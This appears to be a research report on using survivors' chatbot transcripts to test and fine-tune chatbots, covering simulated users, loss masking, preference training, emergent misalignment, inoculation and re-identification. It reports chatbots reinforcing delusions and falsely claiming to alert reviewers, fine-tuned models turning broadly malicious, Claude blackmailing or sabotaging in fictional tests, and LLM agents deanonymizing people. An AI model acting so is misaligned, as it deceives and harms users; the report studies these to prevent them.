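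If simulated users recover too easily, they will make chatbots look safer than they are. Results from customer service suggest how large this effect could be. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), AI agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, who were more polite and volunteered what the agent needed to know.

The closest direct comparison in mental health is by Zhu and colleagues, also mostly from Slingshot AI. They fine-tuned a model on real Ash conversations to write like users, then trained it further to produce messages that a second model would classify as real. Chatbot failure rates in conversations with the final simulator correlated strongly with those in real use. Models that were only instructed to act as users did not show the resistant and negative behaviour of real users.

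This is encouraging for simulation, but the best simulator was trained on 160,000 real sessions. It also imitated people seeking support from a mental health app, and someone in a delusional spiral may behave quite differently. No study appears to have compared simulated users with real ones in such a spiral. Moore and colleagues considered testing chatbots with live or simulated users alongside DelusionEval, but found the experiment too difficult to design.

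Researchers could start with the method of *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which gives simulated and real users the same tasks and compares the two groups across many conversations. The Stanford archive could supply the real conversations, though its 19 people are too few to represent everyone.

Until someone does this, simulation is good enough to test whether a particular change, such as adding a delusion, makes a chatbot less safe. It can't replace real transcripts for finding failures nobody has imagined or for checking that the simulated users are realistic. Checking realism may need only a modest number of donated transcripts, which researchers could keep in a secure enclave.

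### The same model in a different setting

None of the three simulation studies tested a chatbot in the app that people use. The Princeton audit *LLM Spirals of Delusion* gives a good reason to do so. A model played the user for 20 turns from each of 14 opening messages, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand. The researchers also ran the same openings through the API, using versions OpenAI offers for evaluating the chat models. Two research assistants graded every reply for behaviours such as flattering the user, reinforcing delusions and pushing back.

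GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less between the two and behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT. A developer therefore can't adjust API results by a fixed amount to estimate how a model behaves in ChatGPT.

Results also varied with the test date. GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as good behaviour when tested through the API in August 2025. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name hadn't changed.

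The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations per setting and agreement between the graders was moderate. The audit also couldn't test ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats. Still, differences this large could easily outweigh the benefit of using a survivor's real words.

### Consent for a story drawn from someone's life

Simulation exposes much less of a person than a transcript does, but it can still use that person's story. Aquilina and colleagues write that nobody could trace their personas to an individual. They used public sources, contacted none of the people involved and mixed details from different cases. The barista seems to fit that description. The paper also summarises 14 of the source cases, including Adam Raine's, so readers can see whose experiences were used but can't match those people to a persona.

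The MIT study changed at least one case too little. In the original, a 35-year-old man in Florida grew attached to a chatbot called Juliette, believed that the company had killed her, and became violent towards his father. Police shot him dead. One simulated version replaces the man with a 16-year-old girl but keeps the chatbot's name, the belief that the company killed her, and the violence towards the father. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues wanted their scenarios to differ from the original cases by more than age and gender, but this one barely does. Anyone who remembers the news coverage could recognise the man.

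The dead man's father might recognise himself too. In the published excerpt, the girl shoves her father into a table and a chatbot tells her it is proud of her. GPT-5 invented the shove, but a reader who knows the original case could think it really happened. A genuine transcript reveals more about the man, but it doesn't attribute invented events to him.

*Lost in Delusion* also draws on the same man's story, so when the two tests agree, it may be partly because they share some cases.

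Researchers shouldn't need permission to give a persona features common to many cases, such as a breakup, lost sleep and a belief that the chatbot is alive. If a scenario closely follows one person's breakdown, they should ask the survivor or the bereaved relatives for permission, or change the scenario until people who know the case no longer recognise it. In the Juliette scenario, the failure to test was that the chatbot encouraged the attachment and never questioned the belief, and a different name and quarrel would have tested that equally well. Replacing number plates with a bus timetable might hide the man from strangers, but Ruth would probably still recognise him if the driver also had a sister who was a nurse.

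The developer of a simulator trained on real conversations should have the same specific consent as for fine-tuning a chatbot, because the simulator could memorise a passage and reproduce it as the words of an invented user.

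## Fine-tuning experiments with harmful examples

A simulator trained on survivors' conversations at least keeps their words out of the chatbot that the public uses. A developer who fine-tunes the chatbot itself on a transcript wants it to avoid the harmful replies, but depending on the method, it may learn to write them.

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a model on survivors' transcripts. But researchers have trained models on wrong health advice, insecure code and abusive forum posts, then measured how widely this harmed the models' behavior and what reduced the harm.

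### How a model learns a harmful reply

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. In ordinary fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

Here xₜ is the next token in the training text. Suppose the old chatbot's reply about Ruth has reached "she is not", and the model assigns the next word, "ready", a probability of 0.2. That token adds −log 0.2, or 1.61, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.5, it adds only 0.69. The loss is the same whether or not the reply was good for the man who received it.

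Developers who fine-tune chatbots usually count only the chatbot's tokens in the loss and use the other person's messages as context. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) did this in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. A model trained this way on a survivor's transcript learns to write everything the old chatbot sent, but doesn't learn to write like the survivor.

### Leaving the harmful reply out of the loss

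The developer can keep the harmful reply in the transcript but mask it, which means multiplying the loss on its tokens by zero. The model still uses the reply as context when predicting what follows, but is not trained to write it.

*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OLMo 1B, a small open model whose makers had filtered toxic text from its training data. The researchers continued its training on four billion tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter. One version learned from all the text in the ordinary way. For another, the researchers masked the 115 million tokens in sentences that a classifier had rated as possibly or definitely toxic.

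The ordinary version wrote far more toxic text. The masked version largely avoided this, and its internal activity separated toxic comments from harmless ones even better than the ordinary version's did. A third version, trained only on the harmless Reddit sentences, showed no improvement in separating them, so the toxic sentences seem to have been necessary for that gain. But the researchers measured recognition with a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, and a model could do well on that measure and still answer a distressed person badly.

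They also tried a harsher method called unlikelihood training, which penalises the model for giving a harmful token a high probability. The loss on that token is −log(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, so the loss is 0.22 when p is 0.2 and 2.30 when p is 0.9. This also kept toxic output low, but the model became worse at predicting harmless Reddit text. Penalising a chatbot's warm replies to a deluded user might likewise make it worse at being warm to anyone.

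Masking is harder to apply to a delusional spiral because the harmful sentences are rarely abusive. "Trust what you have found" could be good advice for a student with an unusual thesis. A toxicity classifier would miss it, so the developer would need a labelling tool such as the one Moore and colleagues built for the Stanford archive. That tool missed little but often raised false alarms. False alarms are tolerable for masking, since each one only stops the model from learning from a good sentence. They would be much worse for unlikelihood training, because the model would learn to avoid the good sentence.

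Masking may also leave the model little to learn from, because if the developer masks every harmful reply and doesn't count the man's messages, much of the transcript contributes nothing to the loss. The developer could instead leave the harmful reply visible and add a corrected reply after the man's next message. This would train the model to recover from a conversation that had already gone wrong, as Claude has to in Anthropic's prefilling test.

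Masking also doesn't protect privacy very well. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on profiles of invented authors and masked the names. The share of answers that gave an author's name fell from 34.3% with ordinary training to 4.1% with masking, but the share of questions about the authors that the model answered fully correctly fell only from 28.2% to 20.8%. If a developer masked Ruth's name, the model could still learn that a man who saw messages in number plates had a sister who was a nurse. *Surprise Masking* (2026) also warns that masked text stays in the model's context, so the method can't formally guarantee privacy.

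### Corrected replies and preference pairs

Replacing the harmful reply with a clinician's version avoids most of these problems, but the model misses anything it might have learned from comparing the two.

Preference training keeps the comparison. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a widely used form, known as DPO, which needs only pairs of replies and a frozen copy of the model from before training. Its loss for one pair is

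L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x) ÷ π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) ÷ π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here x is the conversation so far, y⁺ is the good reply and y⁻ is the harmful one. π is a reply's probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under the frozen copy. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a given gap between the replies affects the loss. The two models are identical at the start, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693.

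Suppose β is 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of the good reply by 5 and that of the harmful reply by 25. The bracket is now −5 − (−25) = 20, and the loss is

−log σ(0.1 × 20) = −log σ(2) ≈ 0.127.

The loss has improved greatly and the harmful reply has almost vanished, but the good reply is now about 148 times less likely than before (e⁵ ≈ 148). The probability removed from these two replies has gone to others that nobody has marked as good or bad. This is harmless if those replies reword Ruth's advice, but dangerous if they tell the man to drive past the clinic and read the plates there.

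Training a model to prefer one response over another can make the preferred response less likely, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They found that this can give training the opposite of its intended effect. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" became more likely. When they used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests, its refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

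The cause was pairs of similar replies. The researchers had the model write two answers to each request, and for more than 70% of requests both answers were refusals. To find the troublesome pairs, they calculated a similarity score,

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺,

where S⁺ and S⁻ are the sums of the internal vectors that the model computes across the good and bad replies. A higher score means a greater risk that the good reply will become less likely. When the researchers adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs that scored lowest, training raised the refusal rate as intended.

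A developer with survivors' transcripts should therefore avoid pairing two replies that both accept the delusion, even if one is gentler. A reply that endorses the delusion about the number plates and one that supports Ruth without endorsing it are probably distinct enough. The developer should still calculate the score, because the number of words that differed between two replies didn't predict the problem. Pairs with high scores also often had a bad reply longer than the good one, which could easily happen if the old chatbot wrote four paragraphs and the clinician wrote three sentences.

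### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

The methods above are meant to stop a model from learning the harmful reply. If they fail, the damage may extend well beyond conversations like the one in the transcript.

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In the most informative control, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the assistant's replies contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. That model did not become broadly misaligned.

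The likely explanation is that training also changes what sort of assistant the model imitates. A teacher's helper and a saboteur can write the same flawed code, but only the saboteur would hide the flaw from a user who trusted it. Most harmful replies in survivors' transcripts are like the saboteur's code, because the user was sincere and had not asked for an example of bad advice.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each subject, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, which they defined as showing malicious intent towards people or promoting illegal or unethical acts. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly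 larger effect, perhaps because some obviously wrong ones were so absurd that the model learned to write satire.

Other experiments mixed good and bad answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, whereas with code it took three quarters. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the model still passed the behavioural test, but an internal feature associated with toxic characters was already more active. The archive has 391,562 messages, far more than 6,000, so a shortage of data would not protect a developer who trained on them carelessly.

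Later experiments found effects of similar size. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model fine-tuned on medical examples gave 360 misaligned answers out of 1,344 (26.8%) to questions outside medicine. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates from 16.67% to 35%. It also found that internal features associated with manipulation and role play had become stronger, while those associated with crisis response and empathetic language had become weaker. The researchers labelled the features by hand, and most of those that changed had no obvious connection to safety, but a weaker response to crises would be a serious problem in a chatbot for people in distress.

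There is good evidence that the effect is less widespread than these results suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. They also note that the original 20% rate came from eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Medical examples may affect smaller models more easily, since an earlier study they cite found a rate of about 42% in a model with 32 billion weights.

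Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped five of their seven affected training runs after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task but before misalignment appeared. Early stopping is useful to a company that wants the narrow skill without the side effects, but it helps much less with a survivor's transcript, because the narrow skill the model would learn is how to feed a delusion. It was also less reliable with medical examples, where it prevented misalignment from spreading in 67% of cases.

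The amount of harmful text in the fine-tuning data is a poor predictor of how misaligned a model becomes. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), one selection of 5% of the harmful examples produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size produced 20%. A developer therefore can't assume that fine-tuning on a small number of transcripts is safe.

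It is also unclear which behaviours a model would pick up from training on transcripts of a delusional spiral. The chatbot in these transcripts was usually admiring and affectionate, so a model trained on its replies might start flattering everyone, or claim to have feelings even when asked for a recipe. Standard test questions about world domination could miss this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports separate results for eight kinds of misbehaviour instead of the usual single misalignment rate, and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. A test of survivors' transcripts would need the same design, with sycophancy and claims of sentience among the behaviours measured.

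### Inoculation and repair

Inoculation prompting uses the effect seen in the classroom control. Before fine-tuning, the developer edits the harmful examples to include an instruction to produce the bad behaviour. The instruction is not included when people later use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried this by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Afterwards the model answered other questions in English, though it still often used capitals. Because the instruction already made Spanish likely, training had to change the weights less to produce it.

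The same method worked against emergent misalignment. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every insecure-code example made GPT-4.1 much less misaligned in general. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a fall in misalignment from about 20% to 3% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. But the inoculated models still wrote insecure code, possibly because the instruction described malice rather than bad code.

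For a survivor's transcript, the developer would have to write an instruction describing the particular failure, perhaps "You confirm users' delusions and turn them against their families". The Spanish result gives some hope that this would suppress the behaviour itself. A second paper on the method, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), suggests a way to choose the wording with little computation. In its small-scale tests, the researchers could predict an instruction's effect in training from how strongly it brought out the trait in the untrained model.

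Good examples can also limit or reverse the damage. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), two small models trained on equal parts bad medical advice and ordinary chat showed negligible misalignment, although one reached 18% when the bad advice was financial. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI retrained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment rate to 0.1%. Correct health advice, though unrelated to the insecure code, reduced it to 0.5%.

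These repairs may be weaker than they look. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports an almost immediate recovery, but the researchers traced most of it to a difference in length between the good and bad replies. After equalising the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious problem when they tested repaired models with ordinary questions, then asked the same questions in a form that resembled the harmful training data. For example, they asked the models trained on insecure code to give their answers as Python code. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

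| Attempt to prevent or repair the damage | Model | Ordinary questions | Questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code as 20% of a mix with good chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code as 20% of a mix with good chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 good chats after the insecure code | GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

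Later training on good chats came closest to removing the problem, while mixing harmless examples with harmful ones mostly hid it. Even a slight resemblance between a prompt and the harmful examples could bring it out. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

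Inoculated models had the same weakness. Some gave misaligned answers when their system prompt told them to be direct and honest, an instruction a company might easily write. The effect was smaller when a model was trained on its own harmful examples. When given the exact training instruction again, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after learning from its own wrong replies and 21.6% after learning from another model's. The replies in a survivor's transcript usually come from another, older model, which is the less favourable case.

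Fine-tuning on survivors' transcripts could teach a chatbot to respond harmfully only when it encounters cues from those transcripts, such as sleeplessness, secret messages and a worried sister. The chatbot could then pass a company's general safety tests but fail with a user whose situation resembled one in the training data. Replay tests on transcripts from people outside the training set would be the right check, because those transcripts contain such cues.

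### Toxic text in general training

Some researchers argue that a model should see harmful text early, before any safety training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B on a constant amount of clean web text and increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a forum with many abusive posts. They raised the 4chan share from zero to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which increased the total training data from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

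The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the more toxic its writing was. The researchers then steered each model by finding the internal directions that separate toxic from harmless text and shifting the model's activity away from toxicity as it wrote. After steering, the models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text produced writing that was less toxic than that of the model trained on none.

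Their explanation is geometric. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. For concept i, the researchers define entanglement as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. If two directions are at right angles, their product is 0, and if they coincide, it is 1. When toxic text is rare, its direction may overlap heavily with something unrelated, and steering away from toxicity then damages that too. In a tiny artificial model, entanglement fell as the researchers added examples of a rare pattern. In OLMo-1B, a simple classifier also detected toxicity slightly better when the model had seen 4chan text, by about one percentage point on average.

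This is weak support for leaving survivors' transcripts in general training text. The benefit appeared only after steering, and the researchers call the 25% share exaggerated and don't recommend it. They also added as many as 5.6 billion tokens, while the whole Stanford archive would come to about 117 million even if its messages averaged 300 tokens. A model with a clear internal direction for insults also may not have one for agreeing too warmly with a frightened user.

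### Whether training on known failures generalises

Even if a developer avoids all these side effects, the chatbot may learn to handle only the failures in its training examples. The best evidence on this comes from a different failure: in fictional tests, Claude acted as an office agent and sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged a rival to protect its goals. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of fine-tuning to remove this behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4.

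| Training examples | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Situations like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The roughly 10,000 examples in the second row closely resembled the test, and Claude behaved well in all of them, but training on them lowered the rate by only seven points. Examples in which Claude also explained its values worked much better. The advice examples in the last row were less like the test, because the user had the dilemma and Claude only discussed it. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data, and the resulting model did best in a broader audit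 of misaligned behaviour. Training on situations like the test had not reduced misalignment in such audits.

The quality of the replies affected the misalignment rate more than the realism of the situations did. Claude improved both the users' messages and its own replies before the researchers used them. The misalignment rate was 2% when the researchers skipped the improvement to the messages and 19% when they skipped the final rewriting of the replies.

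This suggests that the clinician's work on a survivor's transcript is more valuable than the man's exact words. A corrected reply that only tells him to see a doctor might teach the model little. A better one would explain why the chatbot won't confirm a message it has no evidence for, and why Ruth may have noticed something he can't. The developer could write such replies to invented messages and save the real transcripts for testing. But Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for some narrow faults, such as falling for a particular trick. If a chatbot kept claiming to have alerted human reviewers, as ChatGPT did with Brooks, training on examples of that exact claim might be enough to correct it.

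A second study includes a failure closer to the survivors' cases. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods for ten known faults in small open models. One was sycophancy, defined as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. For each fault, the agents tried to improve results on three to five tests at once, and the researchers kept another test hidden.

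The scoring discouraged narrow fixes. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the training had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on the other scored √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%. A method that closed the whole gap on one test and none of it on the other scored zero.

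The best methods improved results on the hidden test for all ten faults, and the gains held in models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked on only one test, the results did not generalise. A developer who trained a chatbot on DelusionEval alone could therefore improve its score without making it safer in other conversations. However, the sycophancy experiments used a model with only two billion weights, and giving in to a false belief about a fact is a much simpler fault than encouraging a delusion for weeks.

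OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI before its final training. Documents about badly behaved AI made the model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, it made little difference which kind of document the model had been trained on.

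That result suggests that leaving transcripts in general training text may help or harm less than expected, since later training may erase much of what the model learned from them. The order and content of training can still matter. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing the principles the models were supposed to follow. Two models could then learn different values from identical fine-tuning, depending on which principles they had been trained on. Similarly, the same corrected reply to the man might teach one chatbot to respect evidence and another only to mention doctors.

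### How close the analogies are

The nearest thing to training on survivors' transcripts is an experiment in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) on sycophancy towards people who trust AI too much. Instead of using survivors' chats, the researchers had a language model write delusional messages from fictional people, along with summaries of earlier chats that showed whether each person trusted or doubted AI.

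The case for training on real transcripts therefore rests on analogy. The warning about preference pairs probably transfers best, because the DPO loss is the same whatever the replies are about. Wrong health advice is also a fairly close match, since a sincere person asks for help and gets a confident, harmful answer. But those experiments used single invented exchanges with false information, while a delusional spiral can cause harm through hundreds of affectionate replies.

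The training examples in Anthropic's advice experiment are similar to survivors' transcripts, because they were conversations with someone in difficulty. The outcomes the researchers measured, blackmail and sabotage, are less similar to what survivors experienced. The 4chan and Reddit experiments are the least similar overall, because they concern abuse, which is nearly the opposite of what most survivors received from chatbots.

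Researchers could replace some of this guesswork with a small experiment. They would take the messages of, say, 12 donors and have clinicians write a corrected reply to each message. They would also invent the same number of messages, have the same clinicians reply to them, and fine-tune one copy of an open model on each set. They would then replay the remaining donors' transcripts to see which copy did better, and test both copies with ordinary users to see whether either had become cold or suspicious. The donors would have to agree specifically to the use of their transcripts for training, and the transcripts and trained models could stay in a secure enclave. If the invented messages worked as well as the real ones, developers would have little reason to ask survivors for permission to train on their transcripts.

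## Experiments that re-identified people from de-identified text

People who donate transcripts face two privacy risks. Someone with access to the text may work out who wrote it, even after researchers have removed the names. A model trained on the text may also reproduce parts of it for people who never had access. Researchers have measured both risks, but mostly on other kinds of text.

### How four ordinary facts single someone out

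Suppose the man who saw messages in number plates lives in a country of 50 million adults. Even without any names, his transcript reveals his city, his job, an illness and his sister's profession. The percentages below are invented, but none of the facts is unusual.

| Fact | Share of people it fits | Adults who still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in a city with 300,000 adults | 0.6% | 300,000 |
| Works as a teacher | 2% | 6,000 |
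| Has epilepsy | 1% | 60 |
| Has a sister who is a nurse | 5% | 3 |

Multiplying the percentages assumes that the facts are independent. If teachers were twice as likely as other people to have a sister in nursing, six people would fit instead of three. Adding a detail such as a family quarrel or a hospital stay in a particular month would probably reduce the matches to one person.

A person can be the only one who fits a description and still not be identified. No public register lists teachers with epilepsy, so a stranger would have to find these facts elsewhere. But Ruth, a former partner, or a colleague already knows them.

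Researchers showed years before ChatGPT existed that people could be re-identified from de-identified structured records. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that zip code, birth date and gender single out 87% of the US population, and that four places and times single out 95% of people in mobile phone records.

Conversations with chatbots can reveal more than searches because chatbots ask questions. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone with an injured knee. Searching for "knee pain" reveals very little, but a chatbot may ask how the injury happened, and the answer may include when, where and during which sport.

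In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tested how much people reveal about themselves in such conversations. They had Claude play 240 people, with profiles from a US health survey, who wrote to a chatbot about their mental health, and told it to treat personal information as private by default. A second model, which read only the conversation, still inferred 33 to 41% of 21 facts about each person, such as age, occupation and use of medication. When it inferred a fact, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about the person's mental health, and short conversations were not noticeably safer than long ones. The people were simulated and many of the facts were broad, so the experiment measured how much personal information was exposed,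 not whether someone could be identified from it.

### What the experiments found

Language models that can search the web can now quickly and cheaply identify a person from a set of facts, a task that used to take a skilled investigator hours.

Several of the experiments used interviews that Anthropic released in December 2025. Anthropic had asked 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work, and had redacted some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the interviews with the 24 scientists who mentioned published work and linked six of them to specific publications. Some of these were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

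In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended this to all 1,250 interviews. Because nobody outside Anthropic could check the names, they also generated 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had publicly identified themselves on Reddit. The table compares these results with those for other kinds of text.

| Study | Text | People | Correctly identified | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | Hacker News posts | 338 | 226 (67%) | 25 wrong names |
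| Lermen and colleagues | LinkedIn profiles, matched to 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 987 | 45.1% | 1% of matches |
| Li | Anthropic interviews with scientists | 24 | 6 (25%) | 1 further match rejected |
| Lermen and colleagues | Anthropic interviews with scientists | 33 | 9 (27%) | 2 wrong names |
| Wen and Li | All Anthropic interviews | 1,250 | 43 (3.4%) | Unknown |
| Wen and Li | Synthetic interviews based on real people | 822 | 47 to 48%, best models | 3 to 11% of high-confidence names |
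| Ko and colleagues | AOL search histories from 2006 | 40 | 10 (25%) | Not reported |

The higher rates come from experiments on people who were easy to find. The Hacker News users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, and the researchers removed the links for the experiment. Ko and colleagues chose search histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. The scientists had described research they had also published under their own names. In the synthetic interviews, the models identified professors about half the time on average and actors only 6% of the time. Many survivors have no public list of works, so 3.4% may be a better guide to their risk than 67%. The 3.4% figure is itself uncertain, since some of the 43 matches may be wrong and the method may have missed other people.

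The experiment whose data most resembled a survivor's transcript used real ChatGPT conversations. Ko and colleagues masked names, email addresses and file paths in 30 conversations from their own research group, which had at most 12 possible users. From all 30 together, a model correctly named one member of the group. Most of the other conversations only narrowed the search to a broad set of people. One success can't establish how often this would happen, but it shows that masking names doesn't guarantee that ordinary chatbot logs are anonymous.

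Wen and Li used standard software to mask the named entities in 143 of the synthetic interviews from which at least one model had already identified the person. The average success rate fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one model still identified the right person in 85.3% of the interviews. Replacing telling details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the average to 34.2%. A developer could change Ruth's job in this way, unless the chatbot's mistake depended on her medical training.

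Naming the wrong person is also dangerous. Lermen and colleagues' system misidentified 25 Hacker News users. A similar mistake with survivors' transcripts could attribute someone's suicidal messages to a person who has never used a chatbot.

When Li reported the findings, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interview script had assured people in the general workforce group that nobody would attribute their answers to them personally. Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their institutions' rules. Anthropic had the participants' permission to publish, but their consent was informed only if they understood that they could still be identified from redacted transcripts. Survivors deciding whether to donate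 transcripts need the same explanation, and they have more to lose if they are identified.

### Linking texts by subject and style

Software can also link texts by the same author without identifying the author by name. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether software could match anonymous chatbot conversations to users whose earlier conversations it already had. The software correctly matched at least one conversation for up to 10% of users in WildChat, the public dataset of volunteers' chats, and for 50 to 75% of a group of about 30 programmers who used coding assistants.

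At the setting that produced these rates, the software also wrongly matched up to 10% of users who had no earlier conversations in the collection. Given 1,000 WildChat users with earlier conversations there and 1,000 without, it might correctly match 100 of the first group and wrongly match 100 of the second. A match would be poor evidence against anyone, though still useful to someone looking for leads.

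The software compared both the subjects people wrote about and their writing style, so the experiment doesn't show how much style alone contributed. But rewriting the messages in a more uniform style hardly reduced the re-identification rate. Correcting a survivor's spelling and removing pet phrases may therefore do little to protect their identity.

### When the story is already in the press

Survivors differ from most people in these experiments because newspapers and courts have already published some of their stories. A reader trying to identify such a donor doesn't have to start with 50 million adults. Suppose journalists have told 300 survivors' stories, and a transcript contains two facts that each fit one story in 20. The number of unrelated stories that would fit both by chance is

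300 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.75.

If the donor's story is among the 300, the reader will often have only one or two candidates. If it isn't, at least one story will still fit by coincidence slightly more than half the time, and the reader may identify the wrong person.

In *Developing Story* (2024), researchers found WildChat conversations in which journalists had used a chatbot to generate articles, and matched them to very similar articles on two news agencies' websites. This was easier than matching a survivor's transcript to a reporter's account of it, because the chatbot had written much of the published text. But many stories about survivors quote the chatbot, and a distinctive quotation could confirm a match just as well.

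The risk can also grow after release. Li warned that more of the scientists would become identifiable as they published their papers. Similarly, a transcript that nobody can link to a person today may match a lawsuit filed next year, and by then researchers can't recall the copies they released.

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), participants agreed to let the researchers share their chatbot conversations after anonymisation. The researchers could replace an address with a placeholder, but they had no reliable way to mask identifying remarks, such as one about becoming an assistant professor in 2018, so they withheld the conversations.

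### When a model repeats its training text

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent $200 on queries to GPT-3.5, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and recovered more than 10,000 passages it had memorised. They counted a passage only if at least 50 consecutive tokens exactly matched text from the web. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses.

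The researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before they published. Their method did not work on the other public chatbots they tested, but it did work on GPT-3.5, which had seemed to memorise almost nothing under earlier methods. Developers therefore can't conclude that a model has stored no private text just because none appears in ordinary conversations.

That text came from the public web. Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot, is a closer precedent for survivors' transcripts because it was trained on private messages from the app KakaoTalk. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) mentions accusations that the chatbot leaked people's addresses and bank details.

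*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. Repetition is the best-documented cause. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four small models on data containing 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each of which appeared between one and 50 times. They then prompted the models with the text that had preceded each one. Two models reproduced at least half of the details that had appeared ten times. A third reached that level only for details that had appeared 50 times. The fourth, VaultGemma, which Google had trained from the start with a privacy method described below, never reached it.

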